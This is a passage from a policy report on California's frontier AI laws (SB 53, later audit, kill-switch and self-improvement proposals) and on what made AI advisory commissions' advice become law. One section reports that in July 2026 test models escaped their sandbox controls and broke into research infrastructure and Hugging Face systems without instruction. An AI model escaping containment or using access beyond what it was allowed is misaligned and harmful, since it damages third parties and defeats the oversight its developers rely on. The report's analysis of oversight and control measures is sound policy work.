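The final law cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but it also raised the limit for minor violations. The July amendments had set three tiers. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a fine of up to $10,000, and the company had 30 days to correct a first one. A first knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe carried a fine of up to $1 million, and later ones up to $10 million. The final law replaced these tiers with fines of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation, and applied them only to large developers. Repeat offenders gained most from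 the change, while a company that files a document late could, in theory, now pay more. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained about million-dollar fines for paperwork errors.

SB 53 follows the group's advice on what whistleblowers may report, so an employee may report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. As in Connecticut's clause, large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, and the protection covers only employees whose job involves managing such risks. The July version of the bill also covered contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. The final law dropped these groups, so an outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw has no protection under this part of the law.

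### Seven weeks with audits

Legislators added outside audits to SB 53 late and soon removed them. The text that reached the Assembly's privacy committee on July 16 did not include them. The committee's staff called the omission the most significant difference from New York's RAISE Act as then written, and said audits were a key element of the group's report that the bill had not yet addressed. They compared a developer that checks itself to a student who grades his own exam.

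Wiener agreed to an amendment that would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company had followed its own safety plan, and whether the plan was clear enough to judge that. A summary would have gone to the Attorney General within 30 days. The committee chose 2030 to give the small auditing industry four years to grow, addressing a concern many people had raised about the group's draft. The committee passed the amended bill by 10 votes to 0.

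By September 5 the bill no longer included the audits. The second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of September 11, lists their removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns" but does not identify who asked for it. The trade groups' July letter could not have objected to the audits, since the committee had not yet added them. Wiener later thanked Newsom's office for helping to refine the bill, so the governor's staff took part in negotiations, but he did not say which changes they wanted.

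The same round of amendments removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer, leaving only yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. It also exempted false statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, and overrode local rules on frontier models. In July, by contrast, the committee had broadened the definition of a catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the later amendments kept the lower figure.

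### What the year cost and what it saved

The table compares the group's main recommendations with both bills. The last column gives their fate in SB 53.

| Recommendation | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety and security practices | Written safety plan, public in redacted form | Published framework that the developer must follow | Adopted |
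| Disclose tests done before release | Assessment required before release | Published summaries for each new model | Adopted |
| Disclose data sources and effects on society | No such duty | No such duty | Left out |
| Have outsiders assess risks | Yearly outside audits | Developers describe how they use outsiders | Weakened |
| Protect independent researchers | No such protection | No such protection | Left out |
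| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers | Employees could report to the state | Covers dangers, but only for risk staff | Adopted, without contractors |
| Combine compulsory and voluntary incident reports | Developers report within 72 hours | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; the public may report too | Adopted |
| Keep thresholds adaptable | A board updates them by regulation | A department recommends changes to the legislature | Weakened |
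| Avoid relying on computing power alone or on company size | Computing power and training cost | Computing power, with a revenue test for heavier duties | Left out |

The table omits several parts of SB 1047 because none of the group's eight principles called for them. They include the shutdown capability, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the checks on customers of computing clusters and the new state board. The July analysis stresses that even the bill's early proposal on shutdowns would only have required developers to disclose whether they could carry one out. Proposals on audits and shutdowns came back before the legislature in 2026.

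The largest loss for public safety is that SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that its own developer judged unreasonably dangerous. Under SB 53, the developer may release such a model if its own framework allows this and it publishes an honest summary of the danger. The penalties are also smaller. For a first offence involving a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

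California also lost a year, because SB 1047's first duties would have applied from January 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. During that year, developers released models that they had linked to biological weapons in their own tests, and the state had no legal right to see those tests.

In return, companies avoided duties that might have been hard to carry out. SB 1047 would have required them to predict what a model could do before training it, and to pay for audits in a market with few qualified auditors. SB 53 mostly requires documents that the leading developers already produce. It also has some advantages for the public over SB 1047, including a standard report on each release and regular information for the state about models that a company uses only internally.

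Newsom signed SB 53 into law 12 months after his request in September 2024, and only three and a half months after the final report.

### Two readings of the report

Supporters of SB 53 say the report gave Newsom a law he could sign. He had vetoed one frontier bill and signed the next, and he had presented the group's work as the way to get from one to the other. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for convening the group. The group's three leaders said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. In July, a coalition of safety and technology organizations had told the Assembly that the report was the foundation of the bill, while acknowledging that the report endorsed no legislation.

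Anthropic's support is further evidence for this view. The company wrote that SB 53 put the group's "trust but verify" approach into practice through disclosure rather than the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic already followed most of the practices the bill required, so complying would cost it little and might cost more for less careful rivals. That gave the company a commercial reason to support the bill, though its argument could still be right.

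A less flattering interpretation is that the report gave credibility to a weaker law. Newsom's first two objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. The new law still covers only the largest models, its heavier duties apply to even fewer companies, and it ignores whether a customer uses a model in a high-risk setting. The group had advised against this kind of test. If those objections had decided the 2024 veto, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 too. Lighter duties are a more likely reason for his signature than better evidence, although a governor could reasonably accept an imperfect test in a less demanding law.

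The trade groups, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, made the same point about the threshold. They quoted the report at length to argue against the revenue test and against publishing details that could help attackers. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed the bill outright and called its definition of catastrophic risk vague. Because the report declined to endorse a bill, both sides could claim its support. The report also never said precisely what an audit law should require, so legislators could hardly be accused of ignoring its advice on audits.

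Legislators also softened the bill's findings. The July draft stated that there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, which is close to one of the group's main conclusions. The enacted text still praises the group but says only that "there is concern".

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave evidence for both readings in September. They wrote that the bill sought to carry out the group's recommendations, but that its enforcement was much more lenient than SB 1047's and that the deleted audits had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Legislators added the disclosure rules just after the report came out and removed the audits 11 weeks later, in response to opponents. The report therefore deserves substantial credit for the disclosure rules and little blame for the loss of the audits. It did make the final bill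 easier to defend, because Newsom could describe SB 53 as "responsive to the recommendations" even though developers would still be checking most of their own work.

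## California, 2026: audits, a shutdown power and a second expert report

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By September Newsom was asking state agencies how to bring back parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In November the agencies recommended outside testing of frontier models, a state power to shut models down, and standby limits on AI that designs its own successors. Legislators introduced bills based on this advice within three weeks, but none of it was law by early December.

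### The first year of SB 53

The public can't yet judge how well SB 53 works, because much of what developers send to the state is confidential. Anyone can read a large developer's safety framework or its report on a new model. But the law exempts incident reports, assessments of the risks from internal use and whistleblower reports from California's public records act, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The state's first anonymized yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due in 2027, as the security company ObjectSecurity notes.

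Keeping incident reports confidential can help hide exploitable flaws from hackers, and a company may be more candid if its rivals can't read what it files. But outsiders then can't tell whether a developer met the 15-day deadline, or what the Office of Emergency Services did with a report.

Enforcement is hard to follow for the same reason. Before seeking a penalty, the Attorney General's office has to learn that a developer left something out or ignored its own framework. Without outside auditors, it depends heavily on whistleblowers, journalists and the companies' honesty.

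In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. They identify several choices California faces in carrying it out, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The sorting falls to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. These choices could decide whether a duty has any effect, since a developer can hardly violate a vague framework.

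Singer and colleagues also want California to build more capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They add a newer problem, recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely and designs its own successors. They call SB 53 a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

People in this small field often move between advisory, industry and government roles. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 working group and write the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, which must file reports under SB 53. Michael Chen, who also helped write the Carnegie report, now works at the office that receives those filings.

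The law's public computing cluster is also still only a plan. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2027, to send legislators a framework for it, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed no filing as of August 2026. SB 1047 would have set the deadline a year earlier, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex.

### Attacks from inside the test environments

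In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

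Similar disclosures about Anthropic and Meta models followed within weeks (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). By November, Newsom's office was referring to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other platforms.

SB 53 did not clearly cover such cases. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists a model evading its developer's control among the law's catastrophic risks, but that term applies only to disasters far larger than the summer's break-ins. Developers must also report a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, or a model that deliberately evades their safeguards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A website break-in doesn't normally injure anyone. The attack on Hugging Face might still have been reportable as an evasion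 of safeguards, but a company could dispute that.

The incidents quickly changed the politics. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had asked for evidence about where the technology was heading, and the attacks on real companies provided some. Early in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Trump described these calls as a "conspiracy", which made federal rules look unlikely and increased the pressure on California.

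Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued on September 14 that voluntary commitments were only a start and that safety would require enforceable standards and independent oversight. His Council on Foreign Relations article, *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, covers just ten weeks of events. OpenAI also asked governments to enact safety and security requirements and support independent assessments.

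### Two laws on outside checks

Newsom signed two laws on outside checks in early September. Both bills were pending when the summer's incidents occurred, so legislators didn't propose them in response, though the incidents may have made the bills easier to sign.

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which check AI for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. Such an organisation might test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. They assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and might check, for example, whether a company had made the disclosures a statute requires.

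The laws address the shortage of qualified auditors, a practical objection to the audits once proposed for SB 53. Certification could help the auditing market grow, and it gives legislators a definition of a suitable auditor to use in later bills.

But neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 is at level 2 because it requires the state to run a certification system. AB 1405 also sets rules for auditors but puts no new safety duty on the companies whose models they check.

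### The September order

On September 18 Newsom signed Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. He cited the summer's hacking incidents and apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products, so the link between these events and the order is explicit. He gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to consult national experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and to report on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

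- requiring large frontier developers to have independent verification organisations based in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations
- having the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file independently verified
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verification organisation checking regularly that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model, including the recent ones.

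The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It put duties only on state agencies. Newsom had changed his mind about a kill switch without prompting from his first group of experts, whose 2025 report did not mention one, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

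Three of the four proposals relied on verification organisations, and California had not yet certified any. Newsom therefore also set deadlines for carrying out the two new laws. The agency must publish its criteria and application procedures for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and complete the first tasks under the law on auditors by December 1, 2027. That law gave the state until January 2029 to set up the registry, so the order could bring the registry forward by about 13 months.

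Even with these deadlines, a law requiring developers to use certified organisations could not work properly in the first months of 2027. Applicants must first see the criteria, apply and be approved. Approved organisations will also need staff who can evaluate a frontier model, and many people with that skill already work for the developers.

Newsom gave the agency 59 days, less than a quarter of the time his 2024 working group had taken. But the agency had a narrower assignment. The working group had to develop general principles for regulating frontier AI, while the agency started with four specific proposals and could draw on the group's report.

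### The November report

The Government Operations Agency released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Four outside experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. The report's main proposals appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency covered all four subjects Newsom had asked about and added two more, state-written minimum standards and a power to limit recursive self-improvement.

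SB 53 holds each developer to promises it wrote itself. The agency's proposal would change that basic design by having the state set minimum standards for companies. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, noted that the state would also gain authority to require corrective action, so a regulator could order a company to fix a weakness instead of only fining it.

Independent testing and verification would continue through training, development and deployment. An auditor who checked a model only before its release could have missed the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators based in the lab would be more likely to see such a problem early, but working alongside the people they judge could make them reluctant to object.

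Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that the agency had let the legislature decide who chooses the evaluators and who pays them. If a developer can do both, an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. The state could assign evaluators and charge developers a fee, but it would need officials who could tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

The report also partly answers the question of which companies to cover. According to AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, heavy investment in AI research would be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This would cover companies that SB 53's revenue test misses because they build a very capable model before they have many customers.

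Developers would need emergency containment plans that outsiders had verified, including a way to shut their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown. Bullock had expected this part to be "kind of silly" but thought the agency had useful things to say about how this power should work. A shutdown order could do little about copies outside the developer's control. Switching off a widely used model would also disrupt businesses that depended on it, so a statute would need to specify who can give the order, on what evidence, and how quickly a company can challenge it.

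The most unusual proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. The state would hold this power in reserve until automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's campaign page, *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*, quotes the proposal: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

The campaigners want a cap now because they think it may be too late to act once the danger is clear. This is a serious objection, since the process could speed itself up and a government needs time to collect evidence and issue an order. But with an immediate cap, officials would have to set a limit before they knew much about how developers use AI in research, and a badly chosen limit could restrict work on safety. A reserve power is useful only if the state can detect the risk in advance, so AVERI wants verification organisations to make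 monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement their first priority.

The comments from Woodside, Bullock and AVERI come from Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise published by Newsom's office, so they are weak evidence of broad support for the plan. Andrew Freedman, another supporter quoted there, expected disagreements over costs, timing and whether the states or the federal government should act. Newsom asked Congress to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

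### What SB 1047 already contained

Several of these proposals resemble parts of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Recommendation in November 2026 | In SB 1047? | Law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety standards set by the state | Partly; a state board would have set standards for audits | No; developers write their own frameworks |
| Outside testing throughout a model's life | Partly; yearly outside audits | No duty; SB 813 only sets up certification |
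| Developers able to shut down their models | Yes | No |
| State power to order an immediate shutdown | No; the Attorney General could have sought a court order | No |
| Wider incident reporting | Partly; reports due within 72 hours | SB 53's narrower definition applies |
| Power to cap recursive self-improvement | No | No |

The shutdown capability is the clearest revival of a provision from SB 1047. The agency's plan for outside checks is stricter than that bill's. But the published summary of the recommendations does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Minimum standards could have a similar effect if the state used them to set a level of danger above which a developer may not release a model.

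### From advice to bills

The report has no legal force. In September, Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session, and AVERI urged him to call one after the report came out. By late November he had not done so. He said then that he was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to agree first, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Under the state constitution, a governor can call a special session alone but can't make legislators pass a bill.

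A special session could save a lot of time, because its laws take effect 91 days after it ends. A California statute passed in a regular session normally takes effect the following January, so one passed in the autumn of 2027 would start in January 2028. Legislators can make a law effective immediately, but that usually takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

To save more time, Newsom announced at the start of December that he planned an executive order letting agencies start preparing for new AI safety laws before the legislature passed them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). Agencies can hire staff and draft procedures in advance, but without a statute they can't make a developer let an evaluator in or shut down a model.

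Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to continue the work. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to move quickly with the legislature to enact strong standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". These measures cover most of the agency's advice. He did not mention a power to cap recursive self-improvement, saying only that he would "calibrate further" where the evidence required it.

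Members of California's new legislature introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, the day it convened, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). In *RTFB: California Bills AB 1 and SB 27*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who supports both bills, analyses these two, which follow the November report most closely. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, is a co-sponsor of both.

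Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 to put evaluators inside the labs, strengthen enforcement, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and provide for emergency shutdowns. It would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, so the bill is unlikely to be overlooked.

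State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, which deals with recursive self-improvement, is much more aggressive. It would limit the proportion of a developer's computing power that goes to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model in research. It could also lead to limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Because the research limit is a proportion, a company could do more research by expanding the rest of its computing. Mowshowitz, who would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, expects "some very good objections" to its main provisions. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

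AB 1 and SB 27 still face amendments, votes in both chambers, and Becerra's decision whether to sign. Amendments removed the outside audits from SB 53 in 2025.

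## What predicted whether advice became law

California enacted a law on frontier developers 12 months after its governor asked three academics for advice. The House task force made 89 recommendations, but Congress still has not passed such a law. Scholars have tried to explain similar differences among older commissions. Most of their evidence comes from American national security commissions, which usually lead to changes within government rather than rules for companies.

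### Tama's study of 51 commissions

In the most systematic study, *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), political scientist Jordan Tama tested three hypotheses on all 51 commissions that reported on American national security between 1981 and 2006. He expected a commission to have more influence if the government formed it in response to a crisis, if the executive rather than Congress created it, or if it had a narrow mandate.

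In *Commissioning Reform*, the introduction to the same book, Tama defines a crisis as a disaster or a government scandal. Such an event makes existing policy unpopular, but officials often can't agree on a replacement. A unanimous report by respected people from both parties gives them one. Presidents can appoint commissions faster than Congress can, and the members they appoint tend to be less polarised, so presidential commissions are more likely to report while the pressure for change lasts. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree and to campaign for their proposals afterwards.

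Tama measured a commission's influence by checking whether the government had at least partly adopted its main recommendations within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, asking them to rate a commission's impact from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median score was 2.95, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of scholarly reviews with a reply by Tama. Scores ranged from 1.33 for a commission on women in the armed forces to 4.61 for the 9/11 Commission.

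Tama (2011) reports in *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War* that statistical tests supported all three hypotheses. The 9/11 Commission is an exception. It succeeded with only one of the three advantages, the crisis, since Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. Tama attributes the rest of its success to its unanimity and its long public campaign.

The ratings are the weaker of the two measures. Some commissions' scores came from only two interviews, and the median was six. One of the reviewers, Loch Johnson, compared a commission on terrorism led by Paul Bremer with the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence. Bremer's scored higher (3.08 against 2.78), although the government adopted none of its main proposals over the next year and a half. Johnson had worked for Aspin-Brown, so he was not neutral, but such a clear mismatch between a commission's score and its adoption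 record is still a problem. Tama replied that the officials who gave ratings could consider influence that outsiders would not see.

One of his examples is a commission that succeeded even though it was created mainly to relieve political pressure. In 2004 President George W. Bush faced criticism because inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, so he appointed a commission on intelligence failures. It made 74 proposals, and the White House pressed the agencies to act on them. Within a year the FBI had a new national security branch, which its director had opposed.

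Bush could give that order to his own agencies, but a governor or president who wants to bind an AI company usually needs a statute. Most of the successes Tama describes are reorganisations, security upgrades or changes in military policy, which would mostly be at level 2 on the five-level scale. Tama expects crises to help commissions on domestic issues too, but his statistical tests did not cover those commissions.

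FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025) attributes to Tama the finding that executive commissions formed after a crisis see about half of their recommendations implemented on average, while commissions formed without a crisis see about 31% fully adopted. The scholarly reviews of Tama's book give impact scores rather than these percentages, so they don't confirm the figures. FDD also uses "implemented" for one group and "fully adopted" for the other, so different definitions could explain part of the gap.

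### What other adoption rates count

The record of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, NSCAI's counterpart for cyber defence, shows how much an adoption rate can depend on what counts as adopted. The commission made 82 recommendations in March 2020. Five years later, staff of its successor at FDD said the government had adopted 80% of them, according to Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* (2025). Their previous yearly assessment listed 48% as implemented and 32% as nearing implementation, which add up to the same 80%. Proposals still in a bill count as nearing implementation if the bill has a clear path to approval.

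In October 2025 only 35% of the recommendations were fully implemented, according to FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025). Nearly a quarter of those once counted as fully implemented had lost that status. FDD pointed to cuts in cyber diplomacy and science programmes and to unstable leadership at the agencies responsible. Yet FDD's *Recipe for Success*, published less than two weeks earlier, put the implemented share at three-quarters.

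Tama counted whether advice was adopted and left out what agencies did afterwards, so he would not have recorded the later reversals. He reasoned that most commissions have disbanded by then and can't influence the result. That is fair to the commissioners, but less useful for finding out whether a rule still exists. New York City's algorithms officer would count as a success under his definition, although the next mayor abolished the post 25 months after it was created.

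Other researchers measured success differently. Thomas Wolanin's 1975 study, which Tama summarises, found that the government acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of 99 commissions. A commission counted as a success even if the government accepted only one important proposal out of fifty. Amy Zegart examined 12 commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the 9/11 attacks and found that they had little effect. She counted only recommendations that were implemented, and the period she studied had few major crises.

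Self-reported adoption rates tend to be too high. Vice President Al Gore's review of the federal government proposed 1,250 actions in 1993 and later claimed that over half had taken effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Presidential Reform Commissions* advises taking that claim "with a grain of salt", though it considers the review fairly successful. Gore had 250 career civil servants working for him and a plan for getting the proposals adopted.

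None of these rates is a reliable baseline for AI. Several are about 50%, but one is a share of commissions, another of recommendations and a third of self-reported actions.

### The AI bodies side by side

The table compares the AI bodies on Tama's three predictors and some practical ones. "Sponsor ready" means someone able to introduce a bill was prepared to take up the advice when it arrived. The months run from the body's creation, or from its assignment if it already existed, to the signature or adoption of a law. A dash means the record is unclear.

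| Body | Convener | Crisis | Mandate | Drafted legal text | Sponsor ready | Successor | Level | Months to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2018 | City Council | No | Narrow: city systems | No | Yes | Officer, then technology office | 2 | 48 |
| Vermont, 2018 | Legislature | No | Broad | – | – | State AI division | 2 | About 48 |
| NSCAI, 2018 | Congress | No | Broad | Yes | Yes | Private group | 2 | Under 29 |
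| EU expert group, 2018 | European Commission | No | Broad | No | Yes, the convener | – | 3 | 72 |
| British taskforce, 2023 | Prime minister | No | Narrow: model testing | No | No | AI Security Institute | 1 | No law |
| Senate working group, 2023 | Four senators | No | Broad | No | No agreed bill | None | 0 | No law |
| Connecticut, 2023 | Legislature | No | Broad | – | Yes, its chair | New working group | 3 | About 36 |
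| Texas council, 2023 | Legislature | No | Narrow: state use | – | – | New council | 2 | About 24 |
| House task force, 2024 | Party leaders | No | Broad | No | No agreed bill | None | 0 | No law |
| Australian expert group, 2024 | Minister | No | Narrow: high-risk AI | – | Yes, until May 2025 | – | 1 | No law |
| Colorado, 2024 | Legislature | No | Narrow: consumer and worker protection | No | Yes | – | 3 | About 23 |
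| Virginia, 2024 | Legislature | No | Narrow: public bodies | – | – | Already permanent | 0 | No law |
| Washington, 2024 | Legislature | No | Broad | – | – | – | 3, if it deserves credit | About 24 |
| California working group, 2024 | Governor | No | Narrow: frontier models | No | Yes | Agency review in 2026 | 4 | 12 |
| Canadian task force, 2025 | Minister | No | Broad | No | No | – | 1 | No law |
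| White House task force, 2026 | President | Yes | Broad | No | No | – | 1 so far | Pending |
| Commons business committee, 2026 | Parliament | Yes | Broad | No | No | – | 1 so far | Pending |
| California agency review, 2026 | Governor | Yes | Narrow: four proposals | – | Yes | – | None yet | Pending |

The two congressional groups are at level 0 because the later laws that resemble their advice came from elsewhere or are only weakly connected to it. The table leaves out bodies whose influence is too unclear to grade, such as the 2019 commissions in Alabama and New York State, and the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which has not yet reported.

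Several of these bodies do not meet Tama's definition of a commission, which requires at least one private citizen. The House task force and the Commons committee, for instance, consist entirely of legislators. This report includes all of them because governments and legislatures use them for the same purpose as commissions.

### Testing the three hypotheses

Three of the 18 bodies date from 2026 and are too recent to judge. Of the other 15, nine led to a statute that adopted some of their advice, counting Washington's task force, which is a doubtful case. This is a loose test, close to Wolanin's, because one adopted proposal is enough.

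**Crisis.** None of the 15 older bodies was a response to a disaster or scandal, yet some of their advice on AI became law. A crisis is therefore not necessary, but these bodies can't show whether one helps.

The events of July 2026 allow a better comparison, because the same attacks on Hugging Face alarmed several governments at once. California's legislators introduced bills within three weeks of the agency's report. British ministers rejected a legal duty to test models before release, the Senate talks stalled, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord. The crisis therefore can't explain why California moved further than the others. This is consistent with Tama's argument that crises make reform possible but don't guarantee it.

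The cyberattacks, including a break-in at a software platform, also put less pressure on legislators than the disasters in Tama's study. CSIS's *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity* made a similar point when it compared the Solarium report with the 9/11 Commission's, whose influence came from Americans' deep dismay at the September 11 attacks.

A crisis can also revive old advice. In January 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of an attack on American soil, and most politicians and journalists ignored it. After September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman turned the commission's main proposal into a bill, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 (Tama 2011, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*). In California, the attacks of July 2026 similarly revived outside audits, which legislators had removed from SB 53.

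The table gives little support to the hypothesis that creation by the executive predicted whether a body's advice became law. Executives convened five of the 15 older bodies, and two of those led to a statute (the EU's expert group and California's working group). Legislatures or their members convened the other ten, and seven of those led to a statute. If only laws that bind companies are counted, the executive bodies had the higher rate, with two of five compared with three of ten.

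Neither difference means much with so few cases. If the nine successes had been distributed at random, the five executive bodies would have had two or fewer of them about 29% of the time.

The executive's aims seem to have mattered more than who created the body. Newsom already wanted safety rules when he chose his experts, while the Canadian government had turned away from regulation before it appointed its task force. American presidents have also created commissions whose advice was not adopted because Congress disagreed. Bush's commission on privatising Social Security won no Democratic support, according to Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*.

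Four of the seven bodies with narrow mandates led to a statute, compared with five of the eight with broad ones. Among the bodies that succeeded, those with narrow mandates tended to be faster, with a median time to law of about 24 months compared with 36 for those with broad mandates. California's 12 months and the EU's 72 fit this pattern, but New York City's 48 do not.

The subject of a body's mandate predicts the outcome better than the mandate's breadth. The bodies in New York City, Texas and Virginia studied government use of AI, and none got beyond level 2. Of the 15 bodies, only California's working group was assigned solely to the regulation of frontier models, and only its advice reached level 4. The British taskforce also worked on frontier models, but its job was to test them. These cases suggest that advice from a body limited to government use is very unlikely to lead to a duty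 on companies. They don't prove that an assignment to study frontier model regulation leads to a law, because only one body had that assignment and succeeded.

### Sponsors and people who could say no

NSCAI had none of the three advantages Tama identifies, because Congress created it, no crisis had prompted it and its mandate was broad. The Solarium Commission had the same disadvantages, as FDD points out, yet Congress and the executive fully or partly implemented 58% of its recommendations within two years of its report.

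Both commissions had sponsors on the committees that write the defence bill, and both gave them finished legislative text. Solarium's staff turned 54 of the commission's 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. Solarium also had some luck. According to its executive director, Mark Montgomery, the pandemic disrupted lobbying in 2020, and legislators who needed material for the defence bill found the commission's proposals ready to use.

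Tama agrees that a commission needs a champion inside government, but says one may appear only after the report. The AI bodies fit this closely. Six of the 15 had a sponsor ready who stayed in a position to act, and all six led to a statute. Four clearly had no sponsor with an agreed bill, and none of those led to a statute. The Australian group had a willing minister, Ed Husic, but its guardrails were dropped not long after he lost his post. The record is unclear for the remaining four.

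This is the strongest pattern in the table, but it is partly circular, because every statute has a sponsor and a sponsor is easier to notice after the bill has passed. Failed bills are a useful check. Scott Wiener was fully committed to SB 1047, James Maroney to his Connecticut bills of 2024 and 2025, and Michelle Maldonado to her Virginia bill, but all of those bills failed because a governor vetoed them or threatened to.

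A bill also needed the consent of whoever could block it. Bills in California and Connecticut succeeded once the governor's staff had joined the negotiations. The Solarium Commission involved the executive branch earlier than most, since four of its 14 commissioners came from there. One adviser told FDD that these officials knew Congress "might make laws that they didn't like" if they did not engage. Commissioner Suzanne Spaulding contrasted this with the usual practice, in which a commission works in secret and hands the executive branch a finished report that agencies then take months to review.

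Drafting legal text helped, but the advisory body did not have to write it. In California, Wiener drafted the text for the working group. A body without such a sponsor would need its own draft more, because its recommendations must attract a legislator who has not been following its work.

Having a successor body is a poor predictor of whether a commission's advice becomes law. Successors are mainly useful for pressing for unadopted recommendations, as former members of the 9/11 Commission did by raising private money and publishing report cards. Britain's taskforce has the best-staffed successor in the table, but its work has not yet led to a statute.

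### Opposition, bills, parties and modest advice

Industry opposition is a rival explanation. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, Tama partly blames passionate opposition for the failure of a 2010 commission on the federal debt, whose proposals would have affected many people's standard of living. He notes that security reforms seldom affect most Americans so directly. AI duties on government resemble security reforms in this respect, but duties on companies affect well-funded businesses that have reason to oppose them. This could explain why New York City, Texas and NSCAI stopped at level 2.

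Industry opposition has been better at weakening laws than at stopping them. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both passed despite lobbying, though SB 53 lost its audit requirement. Opposition also doesn't explain all the failures. The House task force recommended little that companies would have fought, and its advice still produced no clear result.

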